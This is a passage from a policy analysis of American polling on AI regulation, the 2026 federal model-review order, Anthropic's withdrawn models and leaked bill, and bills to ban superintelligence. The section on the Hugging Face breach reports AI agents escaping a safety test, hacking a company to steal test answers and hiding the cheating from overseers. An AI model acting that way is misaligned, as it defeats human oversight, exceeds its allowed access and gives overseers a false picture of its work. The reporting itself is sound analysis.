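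Majorities support regulation even after hearing arguments against it. The Program for Public Consultation (2025), at the University of Maryland, found respondents receptive to the argument that rules could harm innovation, but bipartisan majorities still favored five AI proposals then before Congress. AIPI asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. Support was lowest on a question about national-security testing that included critics' warnings about government influence over private companies.

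### What other pollsters found

Universities, news organizations and commercial pollsters mostly asked about regulation and the pace of AI, not prohibition. Their results confirm that Americans are uneasy about AI and want more rules.

- In the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), from February, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it was too slow.
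- In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from March, 74% thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% in April 2025.
- YouGov (2026) found around the start of April that 75% wanted more regulation and 4% wanted less.
- In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), from February and March, 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% thought it had done too much.

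The pollsters used different methods, which makes the agreement more convincing. Quinnipiac's interviewers called random phone numbers, while YouGov drew on people who had volunteered for its online panel.

Party differences depend on the question. AIPI calls them negligible, and Democrats and Republicans in its polling were only five points apart on an "off switch" for the most powerful systems. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found a much wider gap, with 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans saying the government had done too little. Saying so meant criticizing a government that Trump was running, which probably held some Republicans back.

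Opinion of AI became more negative between 2025 and 2026, but it is unclear by how much. Quinnipiac found that the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to 39%, returning to about its 2023 level. Gallup also offered "equal amounts of harm and good", which 52% chose. Quinnipiac's question had no such middle answer, so some of its 55% may be people who see equal harm and good. Blue Rose Research (2026), a firm that polls for Democrats, found in March that 57% thought AI was moving too fast, but 44% were optimistic about its future and 41% were pessimistic.

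Fear that AI could end the human race has not risen steadily. YouGov found 37% of respondents at least somewhat concerned in March 2025 and 45% in spring 2026, while Roussel and colleagues cite 43% from 2023. They also cite about 60% support for a six-month pause in 2023, slightly below the 64% who told FLI in 2025 that they supported an immediate pause.

Extinction also ranks low among people's fears about AI. In YouGov's spring survey, 18% were very concerned about it, compared with 63% for misleading deepfakes and 45% for lost jobs. But 57% were very concerned about a decline in human oversight of decisions, the second-highest figure on the main list. That worry is closer to loss of control than to complaints about chatbots, and campaigners might reach more people by starting with human oversight.

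Support is weaker for the international agreement that most plans for prohibition require. Fox News (2026) found in May that 51% of voters wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation and 49% wanted it to act alone. About six in ten Democrats favored coordination, and about six in ten Republicans opposed it. When AIPI presented arguments for and against shared safety standards, 55% of respondents were in favor and 26% were opposed. Shared standards are a milder measure than a treaty to stop development, so these results are discouraging for anyone who hopes to get such a treaty through the Senate.

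The government's credibility is another problem. In CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), two-thirds of respondents polled in May thought federal policy probably or certainly would not ensure that AI is used appropriately. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) reported that 80% of voters preferred careful development to a rapid advance meant to stay ahead of countries like China, but that voters disagreed about who should be in charge of it. People can support a ban while doubting that the federal government would enforce it well.

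All these polls are American, and an effective ban would also need the support of other countries, above all China. The French poll that CeSIA uses in its briefings is encouraging for campaigners, but in the polling that David Sacks cited in 2025, Chinese respondents were far more optimistic about AI than American respondents. The question was not about superintelligence, and people can welcome useful AI while opposing AI that cannot be controlled. Still, the result gives no reason to assume that Chinese citizens would press their government for a halt.

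### How much voters care

Politicians also need to know an issue's salience, meaning how much attention people give it and how much it affects their votes. In Rethink Priorities' early 2025 survey, 37% of adults worried about AI "only a little bit" and 19% did not worry at all.

The clearest measurement comes from The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), which polled 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026. It found that 27% thought extinction from AI was likely, but 6% ranked AI among their top two issues. 25% of all voters thought extinction was likely and did not rank AI in their top two. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction was likely and did rank it there, so roughly two-thirds of the people who gave AI that priority did so for other reasons.

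The figures are rounded, so the 2% could easily be 1% or 3%. It would still amount to a few million registered voters, many times more than PauseAI or ControlAI has organized. PauseAI UK's sugar-lobby plan calls for a small, intense minority, and the poll suggests that one exists in the United States, though it doesn't show that those people would attend a meeting.

Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, thinks opinion could change quickly if the danger became real. He compares the issue to abortion. Polls had long shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but they did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022 until the Supreme Court had overturned the ruling. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would raise the salience of AI.

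AI researchers issued their warnings in September, between that June poll and the November midterms, and campaigners tried to turn them into votes. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that the share of workers worried about technology making their jobs obsolete had risen seven points in a year, to 27%. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) found that opposition to data centers rose from 42% in December 2025 to 63% in the summer. The dispute later reached local ballots. Common Dreams described data centers as an issue that had come to dominate the election season, and reported that a Democrat had won a House nomination in Michigan partly by campaigning on it.

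AI was nevertheless not a leading national issue in November. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) listed the economy, healthcare and the Iran war as voters' highest priorities on October 29. On election day, about four in ten voters called the economy the country's most important issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026). That left about three in ten voters for all other issues combined, including AI, though AI's share may well have risen above 6%.

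Concern about AI thus grew most over its effects on jobs, power bills and neighborhoods. This makes people more willing to listen to campaigners, but it also creates the risk Anton Leicht described, that a politician could satisfy many of these voters by restricting data centers and leaving superintelligence alone. In AIPI's June survey, 74% thought AI would become a more important political issue, and 15% thought it would become less important.

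### Why advocates pay for polls

Advocates commission polls partly to learn things other pollsters don't ask about. FLI believed its 2025 poll was the first large public survey of American attitudes toward systems like AGI and superintelligence, and encouraged independent researchers to run more.

Campaigners also want poll results to persuade politicians. Legislators cannot afford to poll every issue, so a summary of public opinion gives them research they would otherwise have to pay for. Hall and Deardorff describe lobbying as a subsidy of this kind. The *AI Polling Memo* (2026) from Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, is one such summary, and it collects favorable findings. Polls can also get a campaign into the news, and FLI timed its poll to come out just before its statement.

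Sponsors can shape a poll's results without falsifying anything, because they choose the questions. The Bullfinch Group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), which the advocacy group Demand Progress published, is an example. Its first AI question was whether AI could become dangerous within a few years, "for instance" by developing biological or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users. The survey then asked whether companies should have to prove their systems safe before release, and 76% said yes. When a plainer question in the same survey presented a trade-off, 54% chose more oversight with slower progress and 23% chose faster progress with less oversight. That is still a large margin, but the 76% figure is more useful to campaigners.

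Sponsors can also choose which results to repeat. Public Citizen reported in a memo that voters trust states over the federal government to regulate AI by more than three to one. In the Annenberg survey, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead. Both results may be accurate, since trusting a state legislature is different from wanting it to lead, but a congressional aide who saw only the memo would get a misleading picture.

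The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) is not neutral either. In its *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026), Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, AIPI's sister advocacy group, cites "our polling" in calling for AI legislation now. Respondents to AIPI's forced-choice questions preferred the kind of legislation the network wants. FLI, which wants a prohibition, found majority support for one with the question it favors.

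The sample in AIPI's sponsored polling does not seem unusually fearful. Its respondents were more concerned than excited about AI by 56% to 18%, while an independent Emerson poll found a wider margin of 63% to 14%. AIPI also had YouGov repeat some of its questions in 2023 and reported closely matching results. Sponsored and independent polls differ more when the wording gives people more options, so comparing them takes more care there. AIPI found that 16% would bar states from regulating AI when it also offered a compromise letting states regulate until Congress acted. YouGov asked only whether the federal government should block state laws, and 31% supported this, 40% opposed it and 30% were not sure.

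Independent pollsters keep finding that most Americans want more regulation, so sponsorship is a weak reason to doubt it. Claims that the public supports prohibition call for more caution, because the evidence for them comes almost entirely from questions that advocates or political allies wrote. An independent pollster could settle much of the argument by asking voters to choose among current policy, mandatory standards and a ban limited to superintelligence, in a single question that states the main objection to each.

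## How far the executive branch was closed, and what insiders still obtained

Advocates argued for going to the public partly because they believed officials in Washington had stopped listening. By late 2025 that was true of David Sacks and the other advisers who set AI policy in the White House, but not of the whole executive branch. Government evaluators kept testing models throughout 2025, and in 2026 the administration took more control over the release of new models than the Biden administration ever had. Safety groups had little say in how officials used that control.

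### What survived 2025

When Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI, he kept its main asset, the 2024 testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI renegotiated both to reflect the administration's priorities. In May 2026 it signed agreements with three more developers, so federal testing covered more companies under Trump than under Biden. CAISI also published some of its findings, including a September 2025 report that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable and less secure than leading American ones.

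The insiders who built the institute in 2023 and 2024 can take some credit for this. But the agreements were voluntary, and they lasted partly because they suited the companies. Voluntary federal testing also gives opponents of stricter rules an argument. In May 2026 the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that companies could voluntarily share new models with CAISI before release, and that a mandatory checkpoint would become a political tool for whichever administration inherited it.

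The safety items in the July 2025 action plan are harder to trace to anyone. Besides items on interpretability, AI control and testing, the plan called for federally funded researchers to buy custom-made DNA only from suppliers that screen for dangerous sequences. The White House did not say who had proposed each item, so an outside group's claim to have won a particular clause is hard to verify. Dean Ball helped write the plan, which suggests that having a sympathetic author on the staff mattered. Most of the items were recommendations to agencies, without deadlines.

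In 2025, Anthropic had good working relations with government technicians but bad ones with the president's advisers. According to *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025), the company irritated White House officials that May by lobbying Congress against the proposed block on state AI laws. Amodei later said that Anthropic had already offered a national standard. Nobody in the White House took up the offer, but CAISI kept testing Claude.

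### Mythos and the June order

In early March 2026 the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the two fell out over military uses of Claude, Axios' *AI+ Government* reported. A month later the company announced Claude Mythos, which gave officials another reason to pay attention to it. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities that Anthropic restricted who could use it.

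Axios' *Scoop* (May 20, 2026) reported that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber had "spooked the government". This was a change, because Trump had earlier cut the budget and staff of the main civilian cybersecurity agency. The White House had drafted an order asking developers to share their most powerful models with the government at least 90 days before public release. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

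Trump then postponed the signing ceremony because he worried that the policy could weaken America's technological lead. Axios' *AI+ Government* concluded that "the accelerationists have won out", at least for now. The delay lasted less than two weeks. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reported the signing on June 2, and BGR found only two notable changes from the May draft. The review period had fallen from 90 days to 30, and the commerce secretary had joined the list of officials to consult.

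The process in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* has several steps:

- The National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks.
- The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
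- A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
- The developer and the government together choose the partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early.

Trump added that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance. The 30 days also end at the release to trusted partners, which could come well before the public release that most press reports mentioned.

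PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) compared this to the reporting requirement in Biden's order, which Trump had revoked 17 months earlier. One critic of the new order, quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, called it a "fairly major win for the safety contingent" inside the administration and a significant loss for Sacks's side. That seems right about the internal politics, but the safety contingent won little on the risks that worry the campaigners, since the benchmark covers cyber capabilities and leaves out loss of control. This matches the reactions to Mythos that Segerie saw among officials.

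Trump's framework followed one insider proposal fairly closely. A few weeks earlier, Ball, by then out of government, and Kevin Frazier had proposed that labs agree to share models with materially new capabilities a few weeks before release. They wanted the models to go to CAISI, but Trump put the NSA in charge of deciding which models the framework covers and gave CAISI's parent agency only a consulting role.

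CAISI was the part of the government that safety advocates knew best. Within days, officials also told it to stop publishing reports on the models it tested while agencies carried out the order, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Gizmodo described a fight inside the White House over who should review models and how much the public should see. In a letter his office released (2026), Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, tried to find out what had happened to CAISI and asked the White House to let it publish its research where possible, because its work helped American developers.

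### Two models withdrawn and a third delayed

On June 12, ten days after Trump disclaimed any licensing requirement, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, the publicly available Claude Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) described the result as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic had to withdraw both models.

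The trigger was apparently Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way to get a model past its safeguards. The news site Transformer complained in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* that the department had run no formal test and had no agreed threshold for what made a model too dangerous. It called the result the worst version of a licensing regime, because the government had acted arbitrarily and only after customers had come to depend on the model. Given the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, outsiders could not tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked.

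The legal basis was also doubtful. US export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the country. But according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, a user who might one day ask a model for something dangerous has only "potential access" to an answer that doesn't exist yet. The Commerce Department has said that potential access is not a release. The department could instead have put the models on its list of controlled items, but the category for model weights was to come from a Biden rule on AI exports, which Trump's officials had rescinded in May 2025.

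The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Commerce lifted the controls on June 30 after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Access began to return on July 1, after 19 days. Bove's (2026) *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* called the settlement a "fragile truce".

On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman told users that this was "bad news" and that the company had planned an open launch, but the government had asked it to hold back. The administration allowed a broad launch on July 8.

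### The licensing argument

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that these events add up to a licensing system, though he concedes that no single step created one. Without authorization from Congress, the government now influences which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may use it, and companies have seen what happened to Anthropic.

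The GPT-5.6 episode is good evidence for Conner. Fable 5 was already on the market when Commerce acted, so that case could be seen as an emergency measure. But OpenAI held back a finished product before launch because officials asked, two weeks after they had pulled a competitor's. A company in that position can hardly regard the request as optional. Against Conner, the order includes a disclaimer, OpenAI did agree to the request, and a real licensing law would apply to every developer and say what each must do to get permission.

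Conner objects that one president can use government power over dangerous models in secret, but does not object to the power itself, and says another administration might have restricted Mythos too. Officials could, for example, give one political party's committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other party's. Conner wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure, court review and a way for Congress to overrule the decision.

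The secrecy grew in August. The White House finished its voluntary framework and went over it on August 4 with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but declined to publish it, as reported by Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended or heard about those meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of the same day, the framework:

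- covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either
- excludes open models, which anyone can download, and says that nothing in it restricts them after release
- limits which employees can use a model during the 30-day review, and requires high-security storage and detailed access logs
- spreads the review among several officials instead of giving it to one agency

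Leaving out open models makes sense if the purpose is to manage a few American companies, but less sense as protection against catastrophe, because a developer can't withdraw an open model the way Anthropic withdrew Fable 5.

Two months later, in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) was still asking which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute depends on early access to American models.

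De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable and asks what would make it a proper process. Officials could keep their tests classified but publish the capabilities that trigger a review, just as export rules have long stated the strength of encryption they cover. Reviews would have a time limit, after which the company could release its model unless the government named a legal power to stop it. The company would get written reasons and a right of appeal. Without such rules, De Mooy writes, the review rests on relationships and politics. That would favor insiders trusted by the officials in office at the time, and those insiders could lose their advantage when the officials leave.

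### What reopened the door

The new security capabilities are the most likely cause of the administration's change in position. It spent 2025 dismissing the risks of frontier AI, then changed course within weeks of the Mythos announcement. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), a legal analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, dates a "remarkable shift" in officials' statements to that moment. Almost every provision of the June order concerns hacking or the defense of computer systems, which also suggests that the security capabilities prompted the change.

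Public opinion explains less of the reversal. A large majority already wanted more regulation in April 2025, when the administration was dismantling safety policy, so public support alone can't explain why the administration changed course a year later. Opposition to AI was growing, and Axios noted in May that it extended into Trump's own party, which may have made it easier for him to sign an order he had just shelved. But a White House responding mainly to voters would probably have focused on jobs, children or data centers, and it would have publicized its framework, which this White House kept secret.

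The companies did not ask for the change either. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) described an industry that had bet heavily on Trump's hands-off approach and was struggling to adjust, and said some executives missed Biden-style regulation. But the companies did help set the terms, and the review period ended up much closer to the 14 days that some of them wanted than to the original 90. Access also cost money. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, and more in the first half of the year than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Its lobbyists met White House and Commerce Department officials during the months when the government was restricting its models.

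Advisers probably mattered most between the postponed ceremony and the signing. Someone persuaded Trump to accept nearly the same text, and the people who had prepared it already worked in the administration. This fits Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying as a subsidy and supports Whittlestone's advice to draft policies early. But the advisers did not create the demand for this policy. A commercial product did, by frightening national security officials, who then received the policy they would have wanted anyway.

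### Anthropic's leaked bill

The fullest example of insider drafting came from the AI company Anthropic. On June 10, two days before it had to withdraw its models, it publicly called on Congress to require independent safety tests for the most powerful models. Quartz (2026) reported that the plan would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. The plan would give the government legal authority to block or delay a release that posed a catastrophic risk.

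Anthropic then turned the plan into a draft bill and circulated it privately in Congress. Politico published the draft on October 16. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, summarized the conditions for blocking a model. The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Commerce would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would register with Commerce and report an imminent risk within 72 hours.

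Safety advocates compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) gives the main objections. The draft would let evaluators certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who was "viscerally angry", noted that the court would have to weigh how blocking a model would harm its developer, its users and the public. The draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of releasing the model.

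Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI such as California's SB 53. Anthropic's would also keep state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, and would never let Commerce set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing group, argued that a law overriding the states should at least create an adaptable federal regime. Hashim did find improvements on FRONTIER in Anthropic's bill, including rules on company security and on AI systems that automate AI research, one of the risks that campaigners against superintelligence fear most.

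After June, Anthropic had good reason to want courts to check the Commerce Department's power over it, and Conner wants courts involved too. But Conner would let the president act first and have the courts review the decision afterward, whereas Anthropic would require the government to win in court before acting. Waiting for a ruling could be fatal in the cases the bill is meant for. An imminent loss of control is also hard to prove, since a system that hides its intentions gives little warning.

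Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, told critics on X that congressional offices had asked what the company's proposals would look like as a bill. He said the draft went to only a few offices and left out some things Anthropic would like to see in law. Some ideas, such as slowing the pace of frontier development, were too new for the company to know whether they could become policy. Cimino admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepted that nobody circulates a perfect bill, but replied that a draft is still what its author is asking for and that Congress may treat it as a starting point.

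The episode shows a weakness in relying on insiders that would exist even if officials were friendly. Anthropic had the expertise and access that safety groups lacked, and used them to write a bill that protected Anthropic from the government. Legislators who received the draft in private might not have noticed what was missing. The company changed its position within days of the leak, once independent lawyers could read the text.

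### What Trump still refused

The administration's new interest in testing did not make it more open to rules written by others. In Utah, a frontier AI bill from Republican state representative Doug Fiefia died in the state Senate in 2026 after the administration sent a letter calling it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia then ousted a sitting state senator, so the bill may return. Republicans control both the Utah legislature and the White House, which makes this a clearer case of opposition to regulation than any dispute with California.

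In the opening lines of the June order, Trump still boasted of "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" on developers and refused to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The administration resisted oversight that would bind the president or that others would control. A state law, a published threshold or a right of appeal would limit what officials could do, while a voluntary framework lets them demand a great deal from one company and nothing from another.

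### Who could still get in

Access to the executive branch in 2026 depended mainly on having something it needed. The leading companies had models for it to review, and they met officials even while those officials were punishing one of the companies. Smaller developers were mostly left out, and companies that the White House did not invite on August 4 learned about the framework from the press. About 100 organizations had early access to restricted models by August, according to De Mooy, but the government had published no criteria for choosing them. University researchers and civil society groups had no way to apply.

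Technical specialists kept a narrower route through CAISI, which gained more companies to test in May but lost its right to publish in June. An evaluator who found a dangerous flaw could still tell the developer or the NSA, but could no longer present the finding to Congress and the public, which had been one of the main reasons for having a government tester.

Advocacy groups had the least access, although some advocates had commented on drafts of federal AI policy in 2023. More than two dozen advocates wrote to the White House asking it to disclose the framework, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain it, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

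Congress was more open to them. In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and lawmakers took notice. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that a bill from Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. In late October Newsquawk (2026) relayed a report that the three senators had been close to proposing it, but that disagreements with Anthropic had put the agreement on hold.

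## Whether the campaigns changed laws, governments and companies

Campaigners against superintelligence have seen several apparent gains since mid-2025. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against blocking state AI laws, legislators in Washington and London proposed to outlaw superintelligence, and in November 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both offered some form of restraint. Politicians and executives might have done all of this for other reasons, so a result that follows a protest is only weak evidence that the protest caused it.

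The evidence that a campaign influenced an official is strongest when the official cites the campaign, acts soon after it, had not taken that position before, and had no stronger reason to act. A citation is weak evidence, because politicians often cite petitions to support decisions they have already made. Timing means little in a month like September 2026, when news about AI came almost daily. A change of position is better evidence, because campaigners tend to work with legislators who already agree with them. Most claims of influence fail because the official had a stronger reason to act, which is also the hardest possibility to rule out. Influence can leave none of these signs if a group drafts a bill and the sponsor doesn't mention it, so it also helps to compare the bill with the group's own texts.

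### The Senate vote on state AI laws

In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, and Senator Ted Cruz championed the provision in the Senate. State officials objected at once. StateScoop counted more than 260 state legislators against it, and Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* reports opposition from 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors.

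Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, opposed the proposed moratorium on state AI laws because it would weaken state protections for children's online safety and consumer privacy. She then agreed with Ted Cruz to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, called the compromise "just another giveaway to tech companies", as quoted in IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. The deal collapsed during a long session of votes on amendments, and Blackburn joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the moratorium. The Senate voted 99-1 to remove it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

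More senators voted to remove the moratorium than had opposed it, because almost everyone who had been willing to accept it must have voted against it once it was sure to fail. The decisive opposition came from a handful of Republicans. According to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025), they argued that the moratorium would let deepfake videos spread, endanger jobs and infringe on states' rights.

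Advocacy groups helped defeat the moratorium on state AI laws. PauseAI and Encode organized phone banks, and the association of state chief information officers thanked the "coalition of organizations and advocacy groups" that had opposed the provision. Public Citizen's *Senate Votes 99-1 To Remove AI Moratorium From Budget* credits consumer advocates, civil rights groups, parents and state lawmakers. Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) that the vote showed how unpopular the moratorium was with voters and state leaders. Both groups have an interest in crediting public opposition. In Accounting Today's *Senate strips AI provision from tax bill*, the moratorium's opponents mostly congratulate Blackburn.

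Outside pressure probably changed this vote, but the pressure that mattered most came from elected officials whose own powers were at stake. Republican senators could side more comfortably with 17 Republican governors than with PauseAI. The senators hardly mentioned superintelligence in their arguments, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) did not publish its call for a prohibition until October. The vote only preserved the states' existing powers, and Trump tried to get around it by executive order in December.

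### The data center bill of March 2026

On March 25, 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt the construction of AI data centers nationwide. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the halt would last until Congress passed laws ensuring that AI is safe and effective, that its economic gains reach workers, and that it does not raise electricity prices or harm communities or the environment. The bill would also ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar safeguards.

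Of all the cases, this bill cites the campaigns most plainly. Its text begins with warnings from AI company heads and from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and it cites both FLI's 2023 letter and its 2025 statement. In the announcement, Sanders quoted the 2023 letter's request that governments "step in and institute a moratorium" if the labs would not pause. The labs had ignored that letter, but three years later two members of Congress used it to justify legislation.

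FLI's two texts supplied part of the argument for the bill, but that doesn't show that they caused it. Neither text mentions data centers, and local opponents were demanding moratoriums on them before Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez took up the demand. Sanders's office pointed out that more than 100 communities had already adopted such moratoriums and that 12 states were considering them. Ocasio-Cortez complained about electric bills, deepfakes and government surveillance.

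### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, more than a thousand AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, escaped from a safety test at OpenAI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that they reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, an AI company, to steal the answers to their assignment. They tried to hide the cheating and acknowledged in messages to each other that they were violating their instructions.

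According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, the agents sent tens of thousands of messages, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident". In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta acknowledged that their systems had also hacked into other companies.

Campaigners had spent years asking politicians to worry about something that had not happened. The breach was small compared with what they feared, but it showed current systems evading human control and hiding that they had done so. Legislators could now understand the danger without relying on a forecast. Any claim about what the campaigns achieved after July 2026 has to account for the breach's effect.

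### The bill to ban superintelligence

On August 10, Sanders wrote to Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg and demanded that they pause. He quoted their companies' own safety pledges, such as OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" if its technology became too dangerous to operate safely. He also warned that the Senate would act if the companies did not pause (Stanciuc, 2026, *Bernie Sanders just told three AI CEOs to stop building*).

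The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act followed in September. Outlets give different dates for its introduction because Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented it twice. On September 3 they announced "forthcoming" legislation and described its main provisions. On September 23 they unveiled the bill itself, which did not yet have a number, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Congress numbers a bill when a member formally introduces it.

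*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The definition also covers any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government. Work on other advanced AI would stop until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans to the department before development and get its approval before public release. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could spend 20 years in prison,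 and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means that the government dissolves the firm.

The words "match or exceed" cover more than FLI's definition, because a system that only matches people across many tasks is closer to artificial general intelligence (AGI). On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as AGI. If Brockman was right, the bill would ban a product that people were already using. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) similarly argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI in use today has the traits they want to ban. This objection applies especially to Casar's list of "precursor characteristics", because the list includes the ability to deceive humans and the sponsors had just described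 agents doing that. The sponsors could answer that they also want to pause today's advanced AI, but then the bill would prohibit much more than its title suggests.

Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, gave the bill "long odds" in a Republican Congress that had failed to agree on much milder rules. In the same week Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted a "more measured approach". Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind.

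The evidence that campaigners brought about this bill is mixed. Sanders and Casar named no campaign group in their announcement and instead cited the July breach and the companies' broken promises. Sanders already wanted a pause, but the ban was a new position, and Axios called him the first prominent American politician to demand one outright. The timing fits the breach better than FLI's sentence, which had been public for almost a year by then. He proposed to ban superintelligence only after the agents escaped. His March bill dealt with construction, and his June bill would have taxed the stock of the largest AI companies to pay for a public investment fund.

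### The British bill

The evidence is much better in Britain, because the campaigners wrote the bill. ControlAI, which briefs legislators on the risk of extinction, had published its draft by May 2026. In *UK ASI Draft Bill*, the group says it worked with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg and that "lawmakers supporting our campaign" would soon introduce the text. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it on September 8, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* names ControlAI as the bill's author.

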